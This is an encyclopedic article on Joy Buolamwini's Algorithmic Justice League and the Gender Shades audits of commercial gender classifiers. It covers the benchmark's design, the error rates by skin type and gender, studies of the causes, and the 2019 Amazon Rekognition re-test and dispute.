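# The Algorithmic Justice League and Joy Buolamwini's Gender Shades research

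## Joy Buolamwini, the Algorithmic Justice League and the software they study

The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) is a non-profit group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that researches the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) and campaigns against them. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded it in 2016, when she was a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Media Lab. Her best-known work is a test of commercial face software, which she published with fellow computer scientist Timnit Gebru. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. That finding later reached companies and lawmakers through a test of Amazon's software, a documentary film, a book and several AJL campaigns.

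### What face software does

Newspapers and politicians tend to call all software that handles faces "facial recognition", but researchers use the term only for software that establishes identity. The difference matters for Buolamwini's work because she first had trouble with face detection, then measured gender classification, and became alarmed about police use of facial recognition.

Face detection, the first step, determines whether and where an image contains a face. The software draws a box around each face it finds but does not identify the person. Facebook, for instance, has used it to put boxes around faces in photographs that people upload. A detector can miss a face or put a box around a patch of background. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (Buolamwini, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2020), a primer for non-specialists, notes that some detectors perform poorly on people with darker skin.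 Missing a face is the more harmful error, because the later steps work only on what is inside the box. If the detector cannot find someone's face, that person cannot open a face-operated lock, however good the matching software is.

Once software has found a face, it can perform facial analysis, which means estimating an attribute such as age, gender or expression without establishing whose face it is. Digital cameras that take the picture when someone smiles rely on it. Developers have built many "emotion recognition" systems around the posed expressions of paid actors, so a label of "happy" usually describes a smile and not a feeling. Errors can be insulting and can also block an application. New Zealand's automated passport system rejected a photograph of a man of Asian descent because the software classified his open eyes as closed. In *Gender Shades*, the master's thesis behind the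 later paper of the same name, Buolamwini (2017) uses this case to argue that developers should test across eye shapes, since testing by broad demographic category might miss the fault.

Gender classification is a facial analysis task in which software labels a face "male" or "female". The products Buolamwini tested used only these two labels. A wrong label could, for example, keep someone out of a single-gender space.

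Facial recognition in the strict sense means matching a face to an identity. In verification, the software compares one face with another, as when a phone checks that the person holding it is its owner. The owner first enrols by giving the phone a picture, which the software turns into a set of numbers called a faceprint. Each time someone tries to unlock the phone, the software makes a new faceprint, scores how similar the two are, and unlocks the phone if the score reaches a set minimum, called the confidence threshold.

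Face verification can wrongly accept a stranger (a false match) or wrongly reject the right person (a false mismatch), and a false mismatch can cost someone their income. Uber periodically asks drivers for a selfie and compares it with their profile picture. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini (2019) told a US House committee about transgender drivers who reported that the check had repeatedly locked them out; one had faced more than 100 checks in 18 months. Another driver was suing Uber for $227,033, alleging that the app failed on Black skin. Her evidence came from press reports and that driver's court filing, so it illustrates the harm but does not show how often Uber's check failed. Even drivers who pass must pull over and lose paid time, a burden she calls "exclusion overhead".

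Identification compares one face with many. The software searches a gallery, the stored faceprints of everyone it could name, and returns one candidate, several or none. An office building may use it to let employees in, and a police force may search its mugshots for a face from security footage. A false match in a police search can point to someone who has no connection with the case and doesn't know a search took place. Police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams in front of his family after a facial recognition system misidentified him. He later received the Algorithmic Justice League's first Gender Shades Justice Award, according to the group's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*.

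In practice, no threshold eliminates both false matches and false mismatches. Buolamwini and colleagues illustrate this with five pairs of photographs and hypothetical similarity scores. As the threshold rises from 60 to 90, false matches fall and false mismatches rise, until at 90 there are no false matches and two false mismatches. False matches are also more common among people who look alike. Systems that made about one false match in 10,000 trials across a diverse international population made about 20 times as many among people of the same age group and region. Even a rate of one false match in 500 would produce about 4,000 false matches a day in a city where 2 million workers each go through one check daily. A single accuracy figure therefore means little without the threshold and the population used to measure it.

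### Training data, benchmarks and audits

Developers build face analysis software by giving a program a large set of examples, called training data, rather than by writing rules for what a face looks like. An algorithm adjusts the program until its outputs fit the examples. For face detection, the examples are pictures with boxes drawn around the faces, and for gender classification, they are faces labelled by gender. Facebook trained DeepFace, its 2014 facial recognition system, on 4.4 million labelled images of 4,030 people.

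Researchers compare finished systems by running them on a benchmark, a fixed set of labelled images. DeepFace scored 97.35% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, then one of the hardest benchmarks, and a Google system reached 99.63% the next year. Buolamwini advised caution about such scores because that benchmark had large gender and ethnic imbalances. A system can score close to 100% and still do badly on people who hardly appear in the test.

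Gaps in which faces one system detects can also pass to the next. The makers of MegaFace, a public collection of face images, used an existing face detector to pick a million pictures from a much larger stock on the photo site Flickr. If the detector tended to miss certain faces, those faces would be scarce in MegaFace and in the training data of systems built with it.

A business can buy face software instead of building it. Microsoft, IBM and Amazon have sold it through an application programming interface (API). The customer's program sends an image over the internet to the vendor's computers and gets back labels and scores, while the model stays with the vendor. Researchers can buy the same access, which lets them audit the software from outside. In this kind of algorithmic audit, the auditor tests a system without access to its code or training data. She sends in images whose correct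 labels she already has, records the answers and compares error rates across groups. She can also repeat the test after the vendor changes the product, as Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini did in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

An outside auditor can measure how much more often a product fails one group than another, but can only infer why, because the vendor keeps the training data private. In her doctoral thesis, *Facing the Coded Gaze with Evocative Audits and Algorithmic Audits*, Buolamwini (2022) adds that error statistics alone do not show how a failure harms people. She proposes pairing them with the evocative audit, which shows a system's failure through a person's experience or a work of art.

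### The Aspire Mirror and the white mask

The research grew out of an art project. In her first year at the Media Lab, Buolamwini took a course called Science Fabrication, in which students read science fiction and built something it suggested to them. A card game about objects from the future gave her the idea of a hall of paintings that visitors could enter to become another being. On 6 October 2015 she proposed something she could build, the Aspire Mirror. It was a half-silvered mirror over a computer screen that laid an animal, a quotation or an admired person's face over the onlooker's reflection. The parts Buolamwini lists on the project's site, *Aspire Mirror*, include a webcam and an off-the-shelf library for face detection and tracking, Beyond Reality Face NXT, which was supposed to keep the image on the onlooker's face as she moved.

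The tracking kept failing when Buolamwini stood in front of the mirror. She gives her fullest account in the Barbican Centre's 2019 exhibition essay *Joy Buolamwini*. One night she came back from a party with a white Halloween mask and, as a last resort, put it on. The mirror worked, but when she took the mask off, the software lost her again. When lighter-skinned colleagues tried it, the software detected their faces almost at once, so she used a lighter-skinned volunteer for the demonstration. According to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Our Mission*, the software had also detected a face she drew on her palm.

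Her accounts vary a little on how complete the failure was. In the essay, the software had trouble following her face consistently; in her testimony to Congress, it failed to detect her until she put on the mask. Both describe a failure to detect her face, before the software could estimate her gender or match her to a name. Journalists often blur this distinction. Mosley, for example, calls the software a facial recognition program in *If you have a face, you have a place in the conversation*.

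The episode is weak evidence because it involved one product and one camera, with no count of how often detection succeeded or failed. Buolamwini met the problem again in UpBeat Walls, a group project that let people paint a trail of smiley faces on a wall by moving their heads. It worked well for lighter-skinned users, but darker-skinned users struggled. UpBeat Walls reused the mirror's code and face software, however, so it tested more faces but not a second product. Buolamwini attributes the problem to training data with too little variety, which left a white mask closer to the software's learned pattern of a face than her own face was. This is plausible and fits the skews she later measured in public face datasets, but the mirror alone could not rule out other contributing causes, such as the camera or the lighting.

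She has written that the problem did not seem urgent to her until 2016, when she read *The Perpetual Line-Up*, a report from Georgetown Law. It showed that more than 117 million American adults, over half, were in face databases that police could search, using systems that nobody had audited for accuracy. She told the mask story in a TED talk that year. Thinking that someone might want to check her claims, she then ran several companies' products on her TED profile picture. Most found no face, and the rest labelled her male.

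The male label was an error of gender classification, the task Buolamwini went on to measure in her thesis. A gender classifier can mislabel only faces that a detector has already found, so her error counts may leave out faces that the detector missed. She therefore calls detection a possible "hidden source of bias" in tests of the tasks that depend on it.

### The coded gaze

Buolamwini attributes these failures to what she calls the coded gaze, the priorities and prejudices of the people who build technology, as reflected in what it does. She first used the phrase in May 2016, in an article on the blogging site Medium calling for an "Inclusive Code" movement. In her interview with Mosley, she called it a "cousin concept" of the male gaze and the white gaze, terms critics use for art and film made from a male or white point of view.

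In her master's thesis, Buolamwini treats a system as discriminatory if it affects social groups unequally, whatever its makers intended. One of her examples is an internal hiring tool that Amazon trained on ten years of its own records. The tool gave lower ranks to applicants whose CVs contained the word "women's" or the names of certain women's colleges, and Amazon scrapped it. In the Barbican Centre essay, she writes that finding the words responsible is fairly straightforward in a case like that, but with faces it can be much harder to tell which features drive a result.

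An outside audit can show that a product fails some people more than others. But the concept of the coded gaze also includes the claim that this happens because the product reflects its makers' priorities. An outside audit alone can't show this, because it requires evidence about how the makers chose and checked their data.

### The organisation

The movement that Buolamwini called for on Medium became AJL. She credits a bookshop talk by Cathy O'Neil, author of *Weapons of Math Destruction*, with prompting her to start it. The Bocoup Foundation, an early partner, helped her set up a website where the public could label face datasets. The MIT Media Lab's project page, *Algorithmic Justice League*, lists her supervisor, Ethan Zuckerman, alongside her as a past member. The thesis sets out AJL's plan to publicise bias through films, talks and exhibitions, find it through research and software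 tools, and reduce it by giving developers better benchmarks and advice.

AJL now has a wider mission of raising public awareness of AI's effects, equipping advocates, strengthening "the voice and choice of the most impacted communities", and pushing researchers, policymakers and companies to prevent harm. It still uses art in this work. The Rockefeller Foundation's *The Coded Gaze* describes an AJL workshop on face surveillance at the Boston Public Library, where people learned to undermine the algorithms by dressing in drag. AJL also runs an online platform for the "excoded", Buolamwini's word for people whom AI has harmed.

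AJL's principles include transparency, outside oversight with redress for those harmed, and affirmative consent, meaning a real choice about whether and how to deal with an AI system. Consent goes beyond the problem with the Aspire Mirror, which a better detector would have solved. AJL now encourages air travellers to opt out of airport face scans, even though the scanners may work well on their faces. Another principle, "actionable critique", commits AJL to ending harmful practices "rather than name and shame". This is slightly at odds with its best-known research, which published error rates under the companies' names.

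The organisation is small, with eight people listed on its website. Buolamwini is founder and president, and Rebekah Tweed is managing director. The others are an operations lead, a communications manager, three senior advisers and an emeritus research director, Sasha Costanza-Chock. AJL also claims the support of thousands of volunteers and sympathisers, whom it calls "Agents of Change".

The Heising-Simons Foundation, one of the funders, describes AJL as a project of Code for Science and Society, a fiscal sponsor (an established non-profit that receives and administers grants for projects). AJL also lists the Ford, MacArthur and Hewlett foundations as current supporters. A MacArthur grant paid for the 2020 primer on face software, and the Rockefeller Foundation supported a project to help people report algorithmic harms and seek redress. All the funders AJL names are private foundations,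 and none sells face software.

The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) announced a tenth-anniversary masquerade in Boston for 14 November 2026, with a livestream for people elsewhere. The programme for the *AJL Decade of Impact Masquerade* included a keynote by Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, a performance by Buolamwini, and a Global AI Justice Award for public pushback against algorithmic harm.

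## How Gender Shades measured error, and what it found

The failures on Buolamwini's TED profile picture involved only one face. To compare groups, she needed many faces from each, and the existing benchmarks had very few darker-skinned women.

### A benchmark of parliamentarians

Buolamwini and Gebru first measured the skew in two benchmarks. IJB-A was a US government set of 500 public figures, whose makers had aimed for geographic diversity. Adience tested age and gender classification using photographs from Flickr. One of them assigned a skin type to one picture of each person. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of the 2,194 people in Adience whose pictures were clear enough to label. Only 22 people in IJB-A, or 4.4%, were darker-skinned women.

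Gender Shades sorted faces by skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries, change over time and cover people who look very different. A benchmark full of light-skinned Black celebrities would look diverse by race but contain almost no dark skin. The second reason was that default camera settings tend to expose lighter skin better, so skin tone could affect the image before any software processes it. The paper labeled skin type using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge skin cancer risk. The scale runs from type I, very pale skin that burns easily, to type VI, the darkest.

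Gender Shades built its own benchmark from official portraits of members of parliament, because these offered similar numbers of women and men, a wide range of skin types and pictories that were free to use. The portraits came from six countries with a high share of women in parliament. Rwanda had the highest share in the world, at 61.3%, and Senegal and South Africa were the next African countries on the list. The other three were Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB) has 1,270 people: 271 darker-skinned women, 318 darker-skinned men, 296 lighter-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men.

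Buolamwini also liked the analogy between parliaments and benchmarks, because both represent a population but do not always resemble it. White people were 8.9% of South Africa's population, but about 20% of its parliamentarians in the benchmark had lighter skin.

The labelling improved between the thesis and the paper. For the 2017 thesis, a single research assistant with no training in the Fitzpatrick scale labelled every portrait. For the 2018 paper, three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labelled gender and skin type, and a dermatologist, Helen Raynham, made the final decision on skin type. The annotators judged gender from names, titles such as "Ms" and the portrait itself. Buolamwini and Gebru then merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker", partly because a label based on a photograph can easily be off by one type. The number of darker-skinned people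 fell only from 596 in the thesis to 589 in the paper.

### The 2017 test

In April and May 2017, Gender Shades tested the gender classifiers of Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on the portraits. Google had no public gender classifier at the time. The study included Face++ because earlier research had found that facial recognition systems from Asia and from the West each did better on faces from their own region. None of the three companies published its classifier's accuracy on a standard gender benchmark.

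| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone | Error gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 20.8 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% | 33.8 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% | 34.4 |

All three systems had their highest error rates for darker-skinned women. Face++ was almost equally accurate for lighter- and darker-skinned men, but it misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women. Averages for all women or all darker-skinned people would have obscured this difference.

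The table's 6.0% error rate for Face++ on lighter-skinned women is probably a misprint. Combined with the 0.8% rate for lighter-skinned men, it would give an average of about 3.1% for all lighter-skinned faces, but the paper reports 4.7%. A rate of about 9.8% for lighter-skinned women would match the reported 4.7%, and the thesis gives 9.9%. The finding about darker-skinned women does not depend on this figure.

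The overall figures look respectable because they are averages. To get Microsoft's, multiply each subgroup's error rate by its share of the benchmark and add the results:

(0.213 × 20.8) + (0.250 × 6.0) + (0.233 × 1.7) + (0.303 × 0.0) = 4.43 + 1.50 + 0.40 + 0 = 6.3%

Darker-skinned women are 21.3% of the people but account for about 70% of the errors, or 4.43 of the 6.3 percentage points in Microsoft's overall error rate. A skewed benchmark can make the same product look more accurate. If Microsoft's subgroup error rates stayed the same but the test faces matched IJB-A's proportions, its overall error rate would fall to about 2.2%.

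These portraits were an easy test, since nearly everyone faces the camera in steady light with a neutral expression or a smile. Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday photographs. The reported error rates may also leave out faces that a product failed to detect. The thesis reports that Microsoft's product was 91.73% accurate on the Senegalese portraits, which corresponds to 122 correct labels out of 133. The benchmark has 149 Senegalese portraits, so the product apparently returned no label for the other 16.

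In her thesis, Buolamwini judged the size of the gaps using the four-fifths rule, a US guideline on hiring that treats a group's selection rate as suspect if it is below 80% of the best group's. She used accuracy in place of selection rate. Every product passed when she compared women with men. When she compared darker-skinned women with each product's best group, IBM and Face++ failed, with ratios of about 66% and 67%, and Microsoft narrowly passed, at 81%. She concluded that a ratio was the wrong tool, since a product that was right for 70% of one group and 68% of another would pass easily. She preferred a minimum accuracy that every subgroup must reach.

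### Two swapped labels

The paper's main results table has a mistake that could change what the headline numbers mean. It defines the error rate as one minus the "positive predictive value" (PPV), which for women is the share of faces labelled "female" that are women. The table also has a row for the "true positive rate" (TPR), the share of women whom the software labels "female". If the rows were named correctly, IBM's 34.7% would be the share of darker-skinned faces labelled "female" that were not women, rather than the share of darker-skinned women it got wrong.

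The table's own numbers show that the names are the wrong way round. For IBM, the "PPV" row gives 65.3% for darker-skinned women and 88.0% for darker-skinned men. Suppose these are really the shares of each group that IBM labelled correctly. Then its answers were, to the nearest person:

| | Labelled "female" | Labelled "male" |
|---|---|---|
| 271 darker-skinned women | 177 | 94 |
| 318 darker-skinned men | 38 | 280 |

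IBM's product labelled 215 of these faces "female", and 177 of them, or 82.3%, were women. It labelled 374 "male", and about 75% of them were men. These shares match the 82.3% and 74.8% in the "TPR" row. If that row were the true positive rate, as its name indicates, the product would have recognised 82.3% of the women, or 223, and mislabelled 25.2% of the men, or 80. Women would then make up 73.6% of the 303 faces labelled "female", but the table has 65.3%.

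The thesis confirms this, because it reports results by true gender and its figures for women and men nearly match the paper's "PPV" row. The headline error rates therefore hold, and IBM did mislabel about a third of the darker-skinned women. The paper's "false positive" row needs the same care, because the share of darker-skinned men whom IBM labelled "female", 12.0%, appears in the error row instead.

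### Whether skin colour is the cause

Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether photo quality could explain the gap in error rates, because the benchmark's darker-skinned people come almost entirely from African parliaments and its lighter-skinned people mostly from Nordic ones, whose portraits tended to be sharper. They looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members' skin types varied most. The gap remained, with error rates for darker-skinned women of 23.8% for Microsoft, 33.1% for IBM and 36.0% for Face++, while none of the products misclassified a lighter-skinned woman.

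That last group had only about 27 people. A product with a true error rate of 10% would have roughly a 6% chance of getting all 27 right, so the result doesn't show that the product is never wrong. Even a 10% error rate, though, would be far below 23.8%. The check makes differences between the parliaments' photographs an unlikely explanation. It cannot separate skin colour from anything else that differs between these women, such as hair or face shape. Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that darker skin alone might not be responsible, and that it might go along with facial geometry or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. The thesis had already suggested hair as a cause, because a model that has learned to associate short hair with men will mislabel women from places where women usually wear it short.

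The thesis also has a result that complicates the usual explanation for these errors, which is that the training data contains too few darker faces. Buolamwini tested a fourth, non-commercial classifier, named after the Adience benchmark. Adience has about as many lighter-skinned women as lighter-skinned men, yet the classifier mislabelled 31.3% of the women and 0.3% of the men. She took this as a sign that the number of faces from each group in the training data might not be the only factor.

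Two later teams tried to isolate the cause by changing one feature of a face at a time. Both teams worked for companies whose face software Buolamwini audited, so they had an interest in the answer. But they described their methods in enough detail for others to judge.

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues at IBM Research (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, rebuilt the benchmark with 1,204 portraits from the same parliaments' websites. They tested the August 2018 version of IBM's product, which correctly classified the gender of 82.5% of darker-skinned women and at least 98.5% of every other group. Then they digitally lightened the skin of the darker-skinned women and darkened that of the lighter-skinned women, leaving the rest of the face unchanged. Most scores barely changed. After lightening, the product correctly classified only five more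 of the 212 darker-skinned women with one method and nine more with another. Darkening caused no errors among the 296 lighter-skinned women with the first method and two with the second.

Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type by itself had a minimal effect. That is fair across all 212 women, but the product had mislabelled only 33 of them by the paper's count, so nine corrections would be more than a quarter of the mistakes. Skin tone looks like a minor but relevant cause of error in this experiment.

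Hair seemed to matter more. The product correctly classified 75% of short-haired and 92% of long-haired darker-skinned women, compared with 90% and 99.5% of lighter-skinned women. Short hair was also more common among the darker-skinned women in the set, at 72% compared with 46%, and 29 of the 33 whom the product mislabelled had it. But the product did worse on darker-skinned women at either length, so hair length cannot explain the whole gap. Muthukumar and colleagues then trained new classifiers on images with the hair cropped out. The best of these still correctly classified about 82% of darker-skinned women and 98% of lighter-skinned women. They inferred that information about hair was unimportant, which goes too far. Their result shows that a gap can arise without this information, but a commercial product may still rely on it when hair is in the image.

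They thought the errors might instead come from facial features. They used a technique that searches for the smallest part of an image sufficient to produce a given label. For women, it picked out lips, eyes and cheeks, often with visible make-up. They suggested that models trained on photos of celebrities had learned to recognise women by mostly European faces wearing make-up. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a simple network they built themselves, not from IBM's product, whose internal workings they could not inspect.

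A team affiliated with Amazon Web Services reached a different conclusion about hair. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) argued that real photographs are a poor basis for conclusions about cause because facial features and hair are often correlated with skin tone and gender. Almost no light-skinned women in PPB have short hair, for example, and very few men have long hair. So the team generated 1,000 sets of eight artificial faces, varying skin tone, hair length and apparent gender while trying to keep everything else the same. Human raters judged what each face looked like. After discarding unrealistic, ambiguous and young faces, the team had 5,335 images.

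Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two gender classifiers on public datasets and confirmed that both did worst on darker-skinned women in a copy of PPB. On the artificial faces, skin tone had no consistent effect, but the classifiers mislabeled women with short hair more often than women with long hair. A regression, which estimates the effect of each feature with the others held constant, also linked errors to facial hair, make-up and age. They concluded that a bias about hair length can look like a bias against darker-skinned women if nobody controls for hair.

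They acknowledged the study's weaknesses. They did not test any commercial product, and their image generator had learned mostly from Caucasian-looking faces. The generator tended to add earrings when it turned a darker-skinned man into a woman. A classifier could use the earrings as a clue, which would lower the error rate for darker-skinned women. The generator also gave some men beards when it lengthened their hair, which may be why long hair did not seem to cause errors for men.

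Both studies found that changing skin tone alone had little effect and that there were more errors on women with short hair. They differ on how much of the gap hair explains, and the IBM figures by hair length suggest that something else contributes. Neither study contradicts the audit's finding, since a product that mislabels a third of darker-skinned women does so whichever feature causes the errors. The cause matters mainly for deciding how to fix the products. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommended training on more short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, whereas Muthukumar and colleagues wanted data that varied by ethnicity, profession, culture and income.

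Later papers often state the cause with more confidence than this evidence allows. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of image generators, attributes the gap partly to unbalanced training data. That may well be right, but Buolamwini and Gebru never saw the companies' training data. The result for skin tone also doesn't necessarily apply to other tasks or to race more broadly. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023), which also used artificial faces, tested facial recognition and found the lowest error rates on White faces.

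### Two genders and six skin types

The error rates in Gender Shades depend on the labels "male" and "female". The three companies did not explain in their documentation whether these meant biological sex or gender identity. Buolamwini and Gebru used the same two labels, but called them reductionist and noted that they ignored transgender identities. In her thesis, Buolamwini argues that such software estimates gender display, meaning hair, make-up and other cues that a culture associates with women or men. If so, a wrong label may show only that a person's appearance doesn't match the cues the software associates with their gender.

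The critics mainly object that better accuracy cannot fix a product that has no right answer for some people. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) cites 2019 tests by Morgan Scheuerman and colleagues, in which commercial services performed consistently worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary people at all. The paper treats gender as something people determine for themselves, which a portrait cannot show. Buolamwini herself wrote in her thesis that people should remain sceptical about using gender classification at all, however accurate it became, because it could be used for covert surveillance or discriminatory advertising.

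The Fitzpatrick scale has problems too. Three of its six types cover people usually seen as White, which leaves three for everyone else. Its descriptions are also a poor fit for people of Asian origin with fair skin and dark eyes. One alternative, the Monk Skin Tone Scale, has ten shades. Doctors can assign a Fitzpatrick type with a questionnaire and an instrument that measures skin colour, but the annotators had only photographs. The choice of countries limited the benchmark further. The benchmark included no parliament from Asia or Latin America and, by the thesis's count, had 54 people of type IV. The results therefore compare people near the two ends of the scale and reveal little about those in the middle.

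*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, by Xiang, Andrews and colleagues at Sony AI (2025), describes FHIBE, a set of 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Everyone in FHIBE agreed to this use, was paid and can withdraw later, whereas PPB used official portraits without asking the people in them. Participants reported their own ancestry and pronouns, so nobody had to guess from a photograph. The team asked for pronouns instead of gender because it considered them less sensitive. FHIBE still uses the six Fitzpatrick skin types, but users can combine them with ancestry, age and hairstyle. Collecting the images this way cost nearly $308,500, and quality checks, legal work and the data platform added about $450,000.

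FHIBE also supports the idea that hair matters. Xiang and colleagues used it to test CLIP, a general-purpose model that matches pictures with text, and found that it often misgendered people whose hair did not fit the stereotype, such as long-haired people who use "he". BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, got pronouns wrong about five times as often for people who use "she" as for people who use "he". Across other tasks, such as face detection, the gaps between groups were much larger when the team grouped people by both skin tone and ancestry than by either alone, which is a reason not to treat one as a stand-in for the other.

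The pattern that Buolamwini and Gebru found still appears in some gender classifiers. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three classifiers on faces from two versions of an image generator, and two of the three did worst on Black women. InsightFace, one of the two, correctly labelled only 39.5% of the Black women from the older version and 58.5% from the newer one. These rates are not comparable with those from 2017, because the faces are synthetic and image generators have biases of their own. The third classifier, FairFace, was right at least 95.5% of the time for women of every racial group. It shares its name with a training set designed to reduce racial imbalance, but its result does not settle the argument in favour of better data, because a classifier that Balakrishnan and colleagues trained on that set still did worst on the darker-skinned women in their copy of PPB.

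## The 2019 test of Amazon Rekognition and the companies' responses

On 19 December 2017, before the *Gender Shades* results were public, Buolamwini and Gebru sent the paper to Microsoft, IBM and Face++ with the company names removed. The names became public on 9 February 2018, when the *New York Times* reported the findings. On 24 February, Buolamwini presented the paper at an academic conference, along with IBM's updated results.

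Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, then a researcher at the University of Toronto, later called this procedure coordinated bias disclosure. It closely resembles how security researchers handle a software flaw. They tell the vendor privately, give it time to respond, and then publish the flaw with any fix. Raji and Buolamwini thought naming several competitors at once also helped, because none would want to be the only one that failed to improve.

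Auditors risk legal trouble if they break a vendor's terms of service or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law. *Gender Shades* reduced this risk by using the products as any developer would, through their APIs.

### The re-test of August 2018

On 21 August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark through the three companies' new versions. They also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. One was Amazon, which was promoting its image-analysis service, Rekognition, to police. The other was Kairos, a small face recognition company whose chief executive had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*. Raji and Buolamwini published the results in *Actionable Auditing* in January 2019.

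| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error gap, 2017 (points) | Error gap, 2018 (points) | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.52% | 20.8 | 1.52 | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 | 3.6 | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 16.97% | 34.4 | 16.71 | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.50% | not tested | 22.50 | 6.60% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.37% | not tested | 31.37 | 8.66% |

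Rekognition labelled 85 of the 271 darker-skinned women "male", an error rate of 31.37%. Neither Rekognition nor the Kairos product mislabelled any lighter-skinned men. All five products still did worst on darker-skinned women, but the three companies named in Gender Shades had improved most on that group, without losing accuracy on the others.

These figures leave out faces that a product failed to detect. Microsoft's 1.52% cannot be a share of all 271 darker-skinned women, since four errors would be 1.48% and five would be 1.85%. Four errors among 263 or 264 women would give 1.52%, so the product probably failed to detect at least seven of the 271 women's faces. Counting those seven as errors would raise the rate to about 4%, still far below 20.8%.

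### Whether naming the companies caused the improvement

The timing and pattern of the improvements suggest that the audit had an effect. All three companies released new versions within 190 days of the December notice, and IBM and Microsoft mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced theirs. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, had 2018 error rates similar to those of the named companies in 2017. In *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI*, by the Associated Press reporter O'Brien (2019), Buolamwini said she was surprised to find Amazon where its competitors had been a year earlier.

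But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. Kairos is also a poor comparison because its chief executive had written about the first audit. Both companies updated their software again in autumn 2018, before the second audit named them.

IBM released its new version 66 days after the notice. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, said in MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* that the company had been working on the model for eight or nine months. He said the model was not specifically a response to the paper, although IBM had tested it against the questions Buolamwini raised. The audit may therefore have influenced what IBM checked and announced more than its decision to build a new model.

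The companies may also have tuned their products to the benchmark. Buolamwini had not given it to them by August 2018, but the paper explained how to rebuild it, and IBM did. A product tuned to the benchmark's official portraits could do worse on other photographs. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledged this possibility and recommended testing on a separate, similarly balanced set of faces. The audit probably directed the companies' attention to darker-skinned women, but the re-test cannot show how much they would have improved anyway.

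### The privacy cost of more data

IBM and Microsoft suggested that more varied training data explained much of their progress. VentureBeat reported that Microsoft had expanded its data to cover more skin tones, genders and ages. IBM's new model used half a million images and a different neural network, so outsiders cannot tell how much the data contributed.

In 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset of one million face images, in an attempt to treat darker-skinned people more fairly. Puri told O'Brien that the company's relationship with Buolamwini had informed the dataset. IBM took the photographs from Flickr, where people had posted them under Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse. This created a new privacy problem, because people who let others reuse their pictures had not thereby agreed to join a facial recognition dataset, and many of those pictured had not posted the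 photographs themselves.

Collecting face images with consent is possible but expensive. Sony AI spent about $30 an image on FHIBE, its consent-based dataset, and at that price a million images would cost about $30 million. In her 2019 testimony to Congress, Buolamwini objected to companies and researchers collecting faces without consent. She also warned that more inclusive training data might not close the error gaps.

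### Amazon's objections and the open letter

Amazon rejected the findings. Matt Wood, general manager of artificial intelligence at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, argued its case in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Buolamwini replied on Medium, and in spring 2019 a group of AI researchers answered Wood in an open letter. It had 26 signatories at first and later about 45, according to Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon's Rekognition*. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS. Gebru also signed, so the signatories were not all independent of the research they defended.

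Wood objected mainly that the audit tested facial analysis, while the public concern was about facial recognition. He said the two used completely different technology and training data. In their letter, researchers replied that many in the field regard the two as closely related, and that developers can use facial recognition datasets to train facial analysis models, according to VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis*. Buolamwini argued that a company with bias in one face product probably had bias in others too, according to WHYY's *Researchers say Amazon face-detection technology shows bias*.

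Wood was right that an error rate for gender classification does not measure how often a police search will return the wrong person. But the audit gave Amazon a reason to test facial recognition by group and publish the results. Wood reported one facial recognition test, in which Rekognition compared parliamentary photographs with a million other images and made no false matches at a 99% threshold. He gave no results by group and did not say how many correct matches the software missed.

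The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, sided with Amazon. ITIF's *Note to Press* criticised journalists for confusing facial analysis with facial recognition and said that police do not use software to determine the gender of people they encounter. Buolamwini replied that police can use gender to narrow a search. Her testimony cites IBM, which reportedly gave New York police tools for searching video by hair colour, skin tone and facial hair.

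Wood also complained that the auditors had used an outdated version of Rekognition. Amazon had updated it in November 2018, and in the company's own test of 12,000 images, gender classification was about equally accurate across six ethnic groups. Buolamwini pointed out that some customers keep using old versions and asked how many had switched. The letter's signatories added that ethnicity is not a substitute for skin type, because people of the same ethnicity can have very different skin types.

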